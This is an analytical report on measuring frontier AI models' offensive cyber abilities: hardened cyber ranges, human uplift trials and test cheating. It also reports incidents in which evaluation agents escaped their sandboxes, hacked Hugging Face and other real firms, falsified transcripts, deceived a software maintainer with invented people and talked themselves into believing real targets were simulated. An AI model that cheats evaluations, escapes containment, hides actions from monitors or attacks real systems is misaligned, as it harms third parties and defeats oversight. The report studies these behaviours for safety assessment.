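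The systems sometimes altered their attack code to get past security software, and they found flaws unknown to the researchers. But they also fell for honeypots, left warning signs for defenders and gave inconsistent results across repeated runs. AISI's earlier ranges would not have revealed the first two weaknesses, because they do not penalise activity that defenders could detect. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may be stealthier as well as more capable.

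### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separately administered parts, for office work, network management and research. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, security software runs on the machines, and administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive tasks. The model starts with access to a machine on the network but no login for the company's systems. It has to gain administrative control over the research computers and prove it by recovering a protected form of the administrator's password.

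The designers planted a route through The Last Ones, so a solution existed. They planted none in Zero Energy, and the security review found no known way through, so if every model had failed there, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the task was impossible.

| Model | Attempts solved | Median time to solve |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours |
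| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0 of 12 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0 of 12 | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median time, but news coverage often gave this figure as the model's time.

These samples are only slightly larger than those for The Last Ones, but the differences are far more convincing. Twelve successes in a row imply a true success rate of at least 78% at the 95% confidence level. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5 were equally capable, a split as extreme as 12 of 12 against 0 of 12 would occur less than once in a million comparisons. The failures alone are less conclusive, since 12 in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 22%.

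The Astra models also behaved in a way AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They received only the objective. When known techniques failed, they formed hypotheses about how the systems behaved and tested them. They also built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. This is better evidence that a model can attack unfamiliar networks than a high score on a planted route, which a model may complete by applying well-known methods in the right order.

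Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first models to solve it did so on every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying the institute had expected it to last much longer. Success rates on the range no longer separate the strongest models, but speed still can, as GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra.

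### Which conclusions survive the caveats

Once it has a foothold inside a small, carefully configured network that nobody is monitoring, GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably reach the administrator's account on its own. The test does not show that the model could get into such a network from outside or stay there once defenders responded, so it does not establish that Astra can hack a well-protected company.

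The doubt about whether the models could get in comes from an error in the range's router, which let them make connections that appeared to come from inside the network. AISI had intended the models to break into the outward-facing machines first, but the error let them reach protected systems without doing so. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's reply that the models still had no passwords and effectively started from "assumed compromise", like an attacker who already has a foothold.

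That reply is reasonable, since professional penetration testers often deliberately begin from assumed compromise because an employee may eventually open a malicious attachment. But accepting it means dropping the claim that the models broke in from outside. Doing Life Advanced does test a start from outside, and the better of the two models there succeeded in only one of ten attempts, even with a vulnerable website to attack.

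The results do not fit well with the stronger objection that the router error amounted to an accidentally planted route. The error gave the models access to the protected systems, but they still had to defeat those systems. Sol presumably had the same access, and it failed every time. Real networks also contain such errors, and attackers who find them will use them.

The lack of defenders is a more serious limit. Zero Energy ran automated security software, but had no person or AI system responding to an intrusion. A longer attack would give defenders more chances to notice it. If they had a 5% chance of noticing each step, an intruder would have only a 19% chance of completing 32 steps unnoticed. A median run of more than 15 hours would also give a security team time to cut off the intruder's access.

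An attacker might reduce the risk of detection by working more slowly or using quieter methods, but Zero Energy gave the models no reason to try. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much weaker at evasion than at attacking networks, although GPT-6.2 Astra may evade detection better. The lack of defenders makes the test more realistic for a company that does not monitor its network at night, or at all.

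Zero Energy also lacked some protections that a well-run company could have. AISI turned off a group of Windows security features because they did not work well in the simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, isolates login secrets from the rest of the system. Since the goal was to recover a login secret, these features might have blocked some of the routes the models used. The machines had no security patches from September 2026 or later, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

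These gaps matter because the second part of OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a model to carry out novel attacks on "hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's Critical rating. The results are strong evidence that the models can carry out novel attacks, because the models were told little and had to work out a lot themselves, but weaker evidence that they can do so against hardened targets. A strict assessor would expect such targets to have current patches and all the standard Windows protections, while a more lenient one could argue that few companies configure their networks as carefully as AISI did.

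The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old machines that accumulate in most companies. The models had less to search, but also fewer weak points to exploit and no employees to trick. This test alone doesn't show whether a large, untidy network would be easier or harder for them.

AISI ran these tests without the cyber safeguards, which limits their value as evidence of what public users could do, but not as evidence of the model's capability. OpenAI says it tightened the safeguards before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, and Thesis9 reports that users who want broader access for security work face extra vetting.

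AISI responds more broadly to the caveats by describing the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolds, larger token budgets or human guidance could all improve a model's performance, and the models had no internet access during the test. This is a convincing response to doubts about elicitation, since even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. But the objection about defenders still stands, because a result can be a floor for what a model can do in Zero Energy and still overstate what it would achieve in a network with an alert security team.

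In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to run separate sets of attempts from outside the network and from an existing foothold. It has also said it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions.

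## Expert red teaming and controlled trials with people

On a cyber range the model works alone, but a criminal using it can suggest another approach when it gets stuck and give it a stolen password. Testers use red teaming and controlled trials to study what people and models achieve together. Red teaming shows what experts can achieve with a model, and controlled trials show how much better people do with it than without it.

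Only a trial measures uplift directly, because uplift is a difference:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

At best, red teaming estimates the success rate with a model's help, but uplift also depends on the success rate without it. Suppose experts break into a test network in 60% of attempts with the model's help. The uplift is 5 percentage points if they would have succeeded in 55% of attempts without it, and 50 points if they would have succeeded in 10%. The red team's record of the attempts could look the same in both cases.

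### What experts can get out of a model

Expert red teamers can adapt as they go. They can correct a mistake in a half-right answer, add a missing detail and ask again, or follow up an ability that no test designer thought to include. GPT-6 Astra took over a hardened browser in expert-led tests. The Frontier Model Forum considers such work slower than automated testing but better at probing complex scenarios and more informative about risk outside the test.

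The results of expert red teaming are hard to reproduce. Without a fixed list of tasks there is no pass rate, and a second team with different skills or an extra week might reach a different conclusion. When the experts fail, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model or the team was weak, and when they succeed, their own skill may be part of the reason. A developer can turn each successful attack into a fixed task and run it on later models, but that only tests for abilities the experts have already found.

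The results of expert red teaming can be hard to interpret. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon's own security teams tried to get the model to write multi-stage malware that security software would not detect, and to find serious flaws in old versions of open-source programs. They judged that the model had capable guardrails because it refused or its content filters intervened when the conversation turned to advanced evasion, but this result doesn't show the model's full ability.

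Amazon's threshold is "material uplift", and in January 2026 *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) concluded from red teaming and external audits that this newer model did not provide it for cyberattacks. Red teaming can support such a conclusion if experts get nothing useful from the model with its safeguards off. But an expert may dismiss an explanation as trivial even though it would get a beginner past the first obstacle. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that every testing method assumes a particular kind of attacker, and proposes that testers specify the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time in advance.

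### What the comparison group should have

The comparison group represents attackers who lack the new model, so it should have everything else they would have, including search engines and ordinary hacking tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that offers a good pattern. Researchers randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. One had the internet with AI models blocked on both the computers and the network, while the other had the internet plus leading models with their safety classifiers off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group, which made it less likely that inexperience with the tools would hide a benefit.

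Whether the comparison group should also have older AI models depends on what the trial is meant to measure. Suppose people succeed 20% of the time with search engines, 45% with a model that anyone can already download, and 50% with the new one. Releasing the new model adds 5 percentage points, while AI as a whole has added 30. The 5-point increase matters most for deciding whether to release that model, and the 30-point increase matters most for tracking the total rise across releases. A trial can measure both by using three groups, one for each set of tools.

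Keeping AI away from the comparison group is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that participants may use commercial models after hours. If a fifth of the comparison group gets the full benefit of AI, a true difference of 20 points would be measured as 16.

The model can also change during a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to keep the model version fixed and monitor who uses it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model may recognise an uplift trial and underperform.

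### How many people a trial needs

Small trials often miss real effects. Suppose researchers expect 30% of people to complete an attack without the model and want to be able to detect a rise to 50% with it. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the rise is real. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

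Here *p₁* is 0.3, *p₂* is 0.5 and *p̄* is their average, 0.4. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The part in square brackets comes to about 1.93, and its square is 3.72. Dividing that by 0.2² gives 93 people per group, or 186 in all.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
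| 30% | 70% | 24 | 41 |
| 30% | 50% | 93 | 159 |
| 30% | 40% | 356 | 605 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 | 738 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people a trial needs. The last row is a problem for safety because few trials could detect a model that doubled the number of beginners able to carry out a serious attack, and such a model would matter a great deal. If a fifth of the comparison group uses AI anyway, the number of people needed rises from 93 to 149.

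The last column uses the stricter standard that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims about AI's effects. That standard makes sense for a young field with many false positives, but it is a questionable default for a danger test, where missing a real effect may be the worse mistake. Under the stricter standard, a trial with 93 people per group would have only about a 49% chance of detecting the rise from 30% to 50%.

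Recruiting on this scale is slow. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended with 527 usable teams.

A crossover trial can use fewer people by having everyone work both with and without AI, in an order that differs between groups. People vary widely in hacking skill, and comparing each person with themselves removes much of that variation. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a crossover study of developers repairing software flaws, needed 60 people in total to detect a medium-sized effect. However, people carry what they learn from the first task into the second.

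### What the cyber trials found

Few cyber uplift trials have been published. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early one, which Meta ran as part of its assessment of Llama 3 405B. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that expertise. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no AI, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with access to the model as a chatbot.

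With the model, the non-experts completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no non-expert finished a challenge in either hour.

The AI session always came second, so participants may have done better in it because they had just practised. On the other hand, some sessions ran into scheduled meetings, and some participants were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers. With about 31 people of each kind and wide differences in skill, Wan and colleagues could detect only large effects. The trial was reasonable evidence against large uplift from a 2024 chatbot, but it could not rule out a moderate benefit for beginners, and it provides almost no evidence about current models.

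AISI later commissioned a larger trial from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Researchers randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three complete attack chains. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of the completion results were not statistically significant, and neither was the gain in speed. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or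 without AI.

An 18-point effect is large enough to matter, but the trial was probably too small to confirm it. Detecting a gain of that size from a baseline of 30% with 80% power would take about 115 people per group. RAND had about 78 per group before separating the novices from the rest.

The models' safeguards also reduced the measured uplift. Half the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those participants had to try three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with their usual safeguards in place, and someone with a jailbreak or an unrestricted open-weight model might have gained more.

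Novices benefited most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people the basic skills or the motivation to keep going. This uplift could increase the number of attackers even if each one remains unskilled. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question how a threshold should weigh small gains for many novices against a large gain for one attacker.

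*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) found a much larger effect. The researchers recruited 40 people and matched them in pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience. One randomly chosen person in each pair could use the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash through the scaffold Claude Code, while the other could not use any AI model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated network, in which only the outer machines were reachable from outside. The researchers also let the model attack the network once on its own.

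| Outcome | People without AI | People with AI | Model alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid security findings, average | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Score weighted by severity, average | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Attacked systems outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The differences in findings and score were highly significant. The gap between 3 and 13 people reaching the internal network was too, by a simple test that ignores the pairing: chance alone would produce a gap this large about 0.3% of the time. With only 20 people in each group, the size of that effect is uncertain, from roughly 20 to 70 percentage points. The highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

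RAND's participants had chatbots that often refused requests. Yu and colleagues gave theirs an agent that could act on the network, and chose a model that rarely interrupted authorised security work. These choices probably explain much of the difference in results, although the participants and tasks also differed.

It is also unclear who gains most from AI. RAND's estimates suggest that novices do, but results from a hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box suggest that experts do. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that experienced teams gained considerably from AI agents while less skilled teams did worse. The competition compared 120 teams using AI with 958 that did not. The article describes no random assignment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. RAND's evidence deserves more weight because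 it comes from a randomised trial, despite the small numbers.

Researchers sometimes estimate uplift without recruiting participants. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues built a benchmark of eight attacks suited to beginners and broke each into harmless-looking steps to see whether models would help. This is quicker than a trial, but it can't show whether a beginner would know which steps to ask for.

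### Whether uplift still matters when a model can attack alone

RAND published its trial in May 2026. In June, its researchers Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, including those that nearly all the human participants had failed to solve in eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts containing no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze.

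Uplift trials are arguably redundant if unaided novices almost never succeed and an agent almost always does. A novice's uplift is then roughly the agent's own success rate, which testers can measure in an afternoon without recruiting anyone. Trials are also slow compared with model development. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined a 2025 biology trial that had found no uplift. They concluded that the models had often given wrong advice where newer models are more often right. Zorz reports that two OpenAI models have now taken over a hardened cyber range without human help. Anthropic sees the same shift toward autonomy in real misuse of its models, where the most dangerous users stand out by letting AI direct the attack.

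In the RAND follow-up, researchers rather than novices typed the prompts, and one model saved time by building on what an earlier model had left on a target. Neither limitation seems enough to overturn the result.

Defenders of uplift trials reply that people still choose the targets, supply access and correct the model's mistakes. Their best evidence is the study by Yu and colleagues, in which 13 of 20 people using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached the internal network and the model alone did not. But the model was run alone only once. Even if it could succeed 65% of the time on its own, as often as the people using it, it would fail a single run 35% of the time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also not one of the models that solved AISI's hardened range.

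The record of participants' actions is more informative. Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 interventions, of which 48% told the model what to do next and fewer than 4% pointed out an error. People therefore helped mainly by choosing a direction, especially after the first break-in, and much less by correcting mistakes. Another 21% of interventions restricted or stopped the model. Professional testers have to do this to stay within the permitted scope, but criminals have less reason to, except to avoid detection.

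The same caution applies to their survey of 167 people with penetration testing experience. In it, 85% would keep a person involved even if a model could do all the technical work, but the reason they chose most often was control of risk and safety boundaries. The result is therefore better evidence about responsible security work than about what an attacker needs.

The argument about access is stronger. A test of the model alone leaves out what people may contribute to an attack. AISI's hardened range gave the models a foothold inside the network, but in a real attack somebody may have to provide one by bribing an employee or buying a stolen password. People may also know which company is worth attacking and which of its systems it can't do without.

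When the concern is novices attacking poorly protected systems, autonomous tests now give quicker and clearer results than trials with people. Trials are still useful where models do not reliably succeed alone, such as against networks with active defenders, and for studying skilled groups, which most thresholds neglect. The design in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which compares experts, novices without AI, novices with AI and the models alone, would suit these cases well. A cyber version would need to add a fifth group, experts with AI, and run the model alone many times instead of once. If the model did as well alone as with an expert, testers could leave people out of the next assessment.

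## Cheating in tests and tests that reached real systems

A model can pass a test by cheating instead of using the ability the test is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to reach the goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. Models have searched the internet for published solutions, attacked the machine running the test and probed the test software for the answer. AISI uses the word without implying that a model intended to deceive anyone.

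A model cheats when it breaks the rules of a test. Contamination is a separate problem, because the model breaks no rule during the test. Whether an unexpected solution counts as cheating depends on how the testers wrote the rules. For example, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 often retrieved ExploitGym's secret string through an unintended flaw. That is resourceful hacking if the instructions ask only for the string, but cheating if they require the model to use the intended flaw.

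### How cheating changes a score

In July 2026, AISI reported that all five models it analysed had tried to cheat on its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model had 475 runs.

| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating | Runs out of 475 |
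|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

Chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks the way a developer trains a model matters a great deal.

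AISI found the attempts by having another language model read the reasoning and actions in each run. Staff checked this monitor against cases they had identified by hand, but it can still miss some, so the rates are minimums. Simpler methods worked poorly. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning alone did not reliably expose the cheating. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases.

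These are rates of attempts, not of successes. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its results. It gives no scores with and without the cheating, but METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks shows how large the effect can be. METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

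| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

A moderate amount of cheating would change an ordinary pass rate much less than a time horizon. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats successfully on 12 and fails the other 38, its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating attempts are discarded and 62% if they count as successes. A time horizon is more sensitive because it depends heavily on the few longest tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of those. METR does not consider any of its three time-horizon figures a robust measurement.

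METR normally counts cheating as failure, so that a model doesn't get credit for work it didn't do. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this can underestimate the model, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. It is better to close the shortcut and run the task again.

### What the Hugging Face incident proves

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym on several models with their cyber safeguards off. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. They got around both restrictions and, between July 11 and 13, broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and took credentials and some private data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

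OpenAI (2026) first described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a later report written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They expected the scoring program to check whether they had used the intended flaw, but OpenAI's version checked only the flag. OpenAI later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the intrusion did not improve the agents' scores.

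A correct flag from these runs does not show that an agent exploited a vulnerability, because the agent could have obtained it without exploiting anything. If OpenAI used the same scoring for the 42.4% it reported for GPT-6 Astra in September, that figure could also include flags obtained in unintended ways, and it would not be comparable with scores from the benchmark's creators.

The break-in is strong evidence of capability because the agents found and used several zero-days against a company with real users, where nobody had planted a way in. The usual complaint that cyber ranges are too small and artificial doesn't apply to this incident.

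However, the incident is only limited evidence that any particular model can hack a company. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that by pooling their work, the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the incident does not provide a success rate. An internal research model did most of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but its best-documented exploit of Hugging Face's servers reproduced one that the research model had already developed. This is much weaker evidence of Sol's ability than if Sol had developed the exploit first.

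The strength of the target's defences is also in question. OpenAI (2026) says in its technical report on the incident that the agents showed they could "successfully attack hardened production environments". But the agents began with 14 user credentials that anyone could have found on the internet. OpenAI's own defences had gaps too. On June 27, its staff had traced suspicious network activity to an earlier ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. The incident supports the claim that such agents can defeat the security of a working technology company, but it doesn't establish that they can defeat one that follows current good practice throughout.

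An assessor also has to separate what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American policy research centre CSIS, points out that a model can be dangerous or misaligned without being both. The agents at Hugging Face were able to break in and inclined to do so without permission. An equally capable model that obeyed the rules would have left no evidence of this kind, so a clean record does not show that a model lacks the ability. OpenAI later found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when run with the instructions and scaffold from its public products. That result concerns inclination, and a criminal could still instruct the agents to attack.

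The incident also made transcripts less reliable for catching cheating. METR found that about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined contained falsified records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. These were small tests, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts, but METR could not rule out having missed larger falsifications. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless METR was working from different logs. Evaluators should keep at least one record of each run outside any system the agent can reach.

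### The AISI and Anthropic incidents

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that could reach real systems without escaping, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could work as a capable human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI then reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

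In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The misbehaviour occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. That rate is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would act this way, because later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left online. Some runs also had faulty instructions that led the agent to conclude there was no permitted solution. AISI does not think the faulty instructions fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

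Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but had connected them to it by mistake. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

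Not all of this fits AISI's definition of cheating. The instructions never specified which systems were in scope, and Opus 4.7 assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Its behavior was reckless, and Anthropic counts it as misaligned, but it wasn't clearly an attempt to get around the test. The successful break-ins are evidence of ability whether or not they were cheating. How strong that evidence is depends on how well the victims had protected themselves, which the tests were not designed to measure.

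### When a model suspects a test

Models can often detect signs that they are being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. In an April experiment, AISI asked an agent in a restricted environment to find out as much as it could about its surroundings, and the agent identified both AISI and the person running the experiment. This shows what an agent can discover when asked, but the experiment didn't measure how often agents would investigate unprompted.

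A model's suspicion that it is being tested complicates tests of its inclination to attack more than tests of its ability. An agent that thinks its targets are fictional may attack them more freely than it would attack real ones, but it still needs the skill to succeed. The main risk to a capability score is sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this as the reason for its behaviour, but it has since withdrawn that explanation. When researchers restarted the run from various points and added clues that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. New copies of Mythos 5 shown the same outputs without the earlier context were also much more likely to judge them real. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased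 towards conclusions that allowed it to continue. AISI describes its own evidence on what the agents understood as mixed.

Repeating such an incident safely requires a simulation, and a model may act differently if it recognizes the simulation. In Anthropic's reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their rate on real systems could therefore be much lower, although the Mythos 5 case shows that a model may also say that a real system is simulated.

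### Whether sealed tests are good enough

The incidents interrupted testing. OpenAI shut down its ExploitGym runs. Anthropic paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for about a month. It restarted the testing with new safeguards, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, announced that most testing could resume after three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs them. AISI still allows internet access, but staff must now justify each use.

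Sealed tests are safer but less realistic, which makes a failure weaker evidence of safety. A real attacker can download tools and read about newly discovered flaws, and a model that fails without these might have succeeded with them. A pass is more convincing in a sealed test, because the model cannot have looked up the solution or received outside help. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, solved Zero Energy without internet access, so a web search cannot explain the result. A developer that wants to show its model is incapable of an attack therefore has more reason to object to sealing than one that has already conceded the danger.

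Testers can recover some of the lost realism by copying tools and public documents into the sealed environment. This is also risky, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident first got out through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Some attacks, such as deceiving a real person who has not agreed to take part, have no safe equivalent. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot fully reproduce real systems and that, after these containment failures, testers should not try to make them do so.

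Live monitoring barely reduces a test's realism until it stops a run. Testers should report stopped runs separately from passes and failures, because counting them as failures would make the most aggressive models look less capable than they are.

Tasks that may be impossible pose the hardest problem. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. AISI now checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route, but the most convincing tests of new abilities, such as Zero Energy, have no intended route, so nobody can check them this way. Letting an agent declare a task impossible and stop would remove some of the pressure to break the rules, but it would also let agents give up on tasks they could have solved. That would lower the measured ability of the models that assessors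 most need to test at full strength.

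## From test results to critical infrastructure and economic damage

Even an accurate score shows only what happens when somebody tries an attack. The harm a model causes also depends on how often people try and on what they destroy or steal when they succeed. Risk analysts combine these in one formula:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × P(success per attempt) × average damage per success

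Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 2,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. A model that doubles the success rate raises it to $40 million, while one that makes attacks so cheap that criminals try ten times as often raises it to $200 million, even if the success rate stays the same.

Capability tests mainly inform the middle term, the rate at which attacks succeed. Even there, they measure success against the testers' targets rather than the ones attackers choose. Tests provide a little information about the other two terms, since a low cost per success means that more people can afford to try, and a model that beats well-protected systems can reach victims with more to lose. But no test of a model can show whether anyone wants to attack a power grid, or how long the resulting outage would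 last.

The number of attempted attacks, their success rate and the damage they cause also affect one another. People who become attackers because of AI may be less skilled and choose smaller victims than existing attackers, so the average success rate and damage could fall as the number of attempts rises. An assessor who estimates the increase in each separately and multiplies the results may therefore overstate the harm.

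In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate every term. The team, led by the research organisation SaferAI, split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. It modelled nine kinds of attack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. For each, the researchers estimated the yearly damage without AI, then how each term would change as AI models scored higher on two benchmarks, including Cybench. Nine security experts supplied estimates for one kind of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the others, the researchers relied on language models acting as experts.

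2025 AI systems increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. No single term explained most of the increase, so looking only at the success rate would have missed much of it. The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities, so the terms that tests provide the least information about are also the most uncertain. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Another reason for caution is that the best models now solve all of Cybench, so a risk estimate tied to it cannot rise however much they improve.

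### Where an attack is expensive

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) relate the number of attempts to the cost of an attack. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they argue that the main danger is AI making the expensive stages of an attack cheap. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take experts months, and such expenses have limited complex attacks to well-funded groups.

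How much time a model saves depends on which stage of an attack it speeds up. Suppose an attack takes 100 days of expert work: 60 to find a flaw, 25 to build the exploit and 15 for everything else. A model that cuts the time to find a flaw by 90% saves 54 days, while one that eliminates the 15 days of other work saves only those 15.

The DeepMind method has four stages. The researchers started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, which Google's threat analysts had catalogued. From these and records of other incidents, they chose seven typical attack patterns:

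- phishing, or tricking people with deceptive messages
- malware
- denial of service, which overloads a system until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- zero-day attacks
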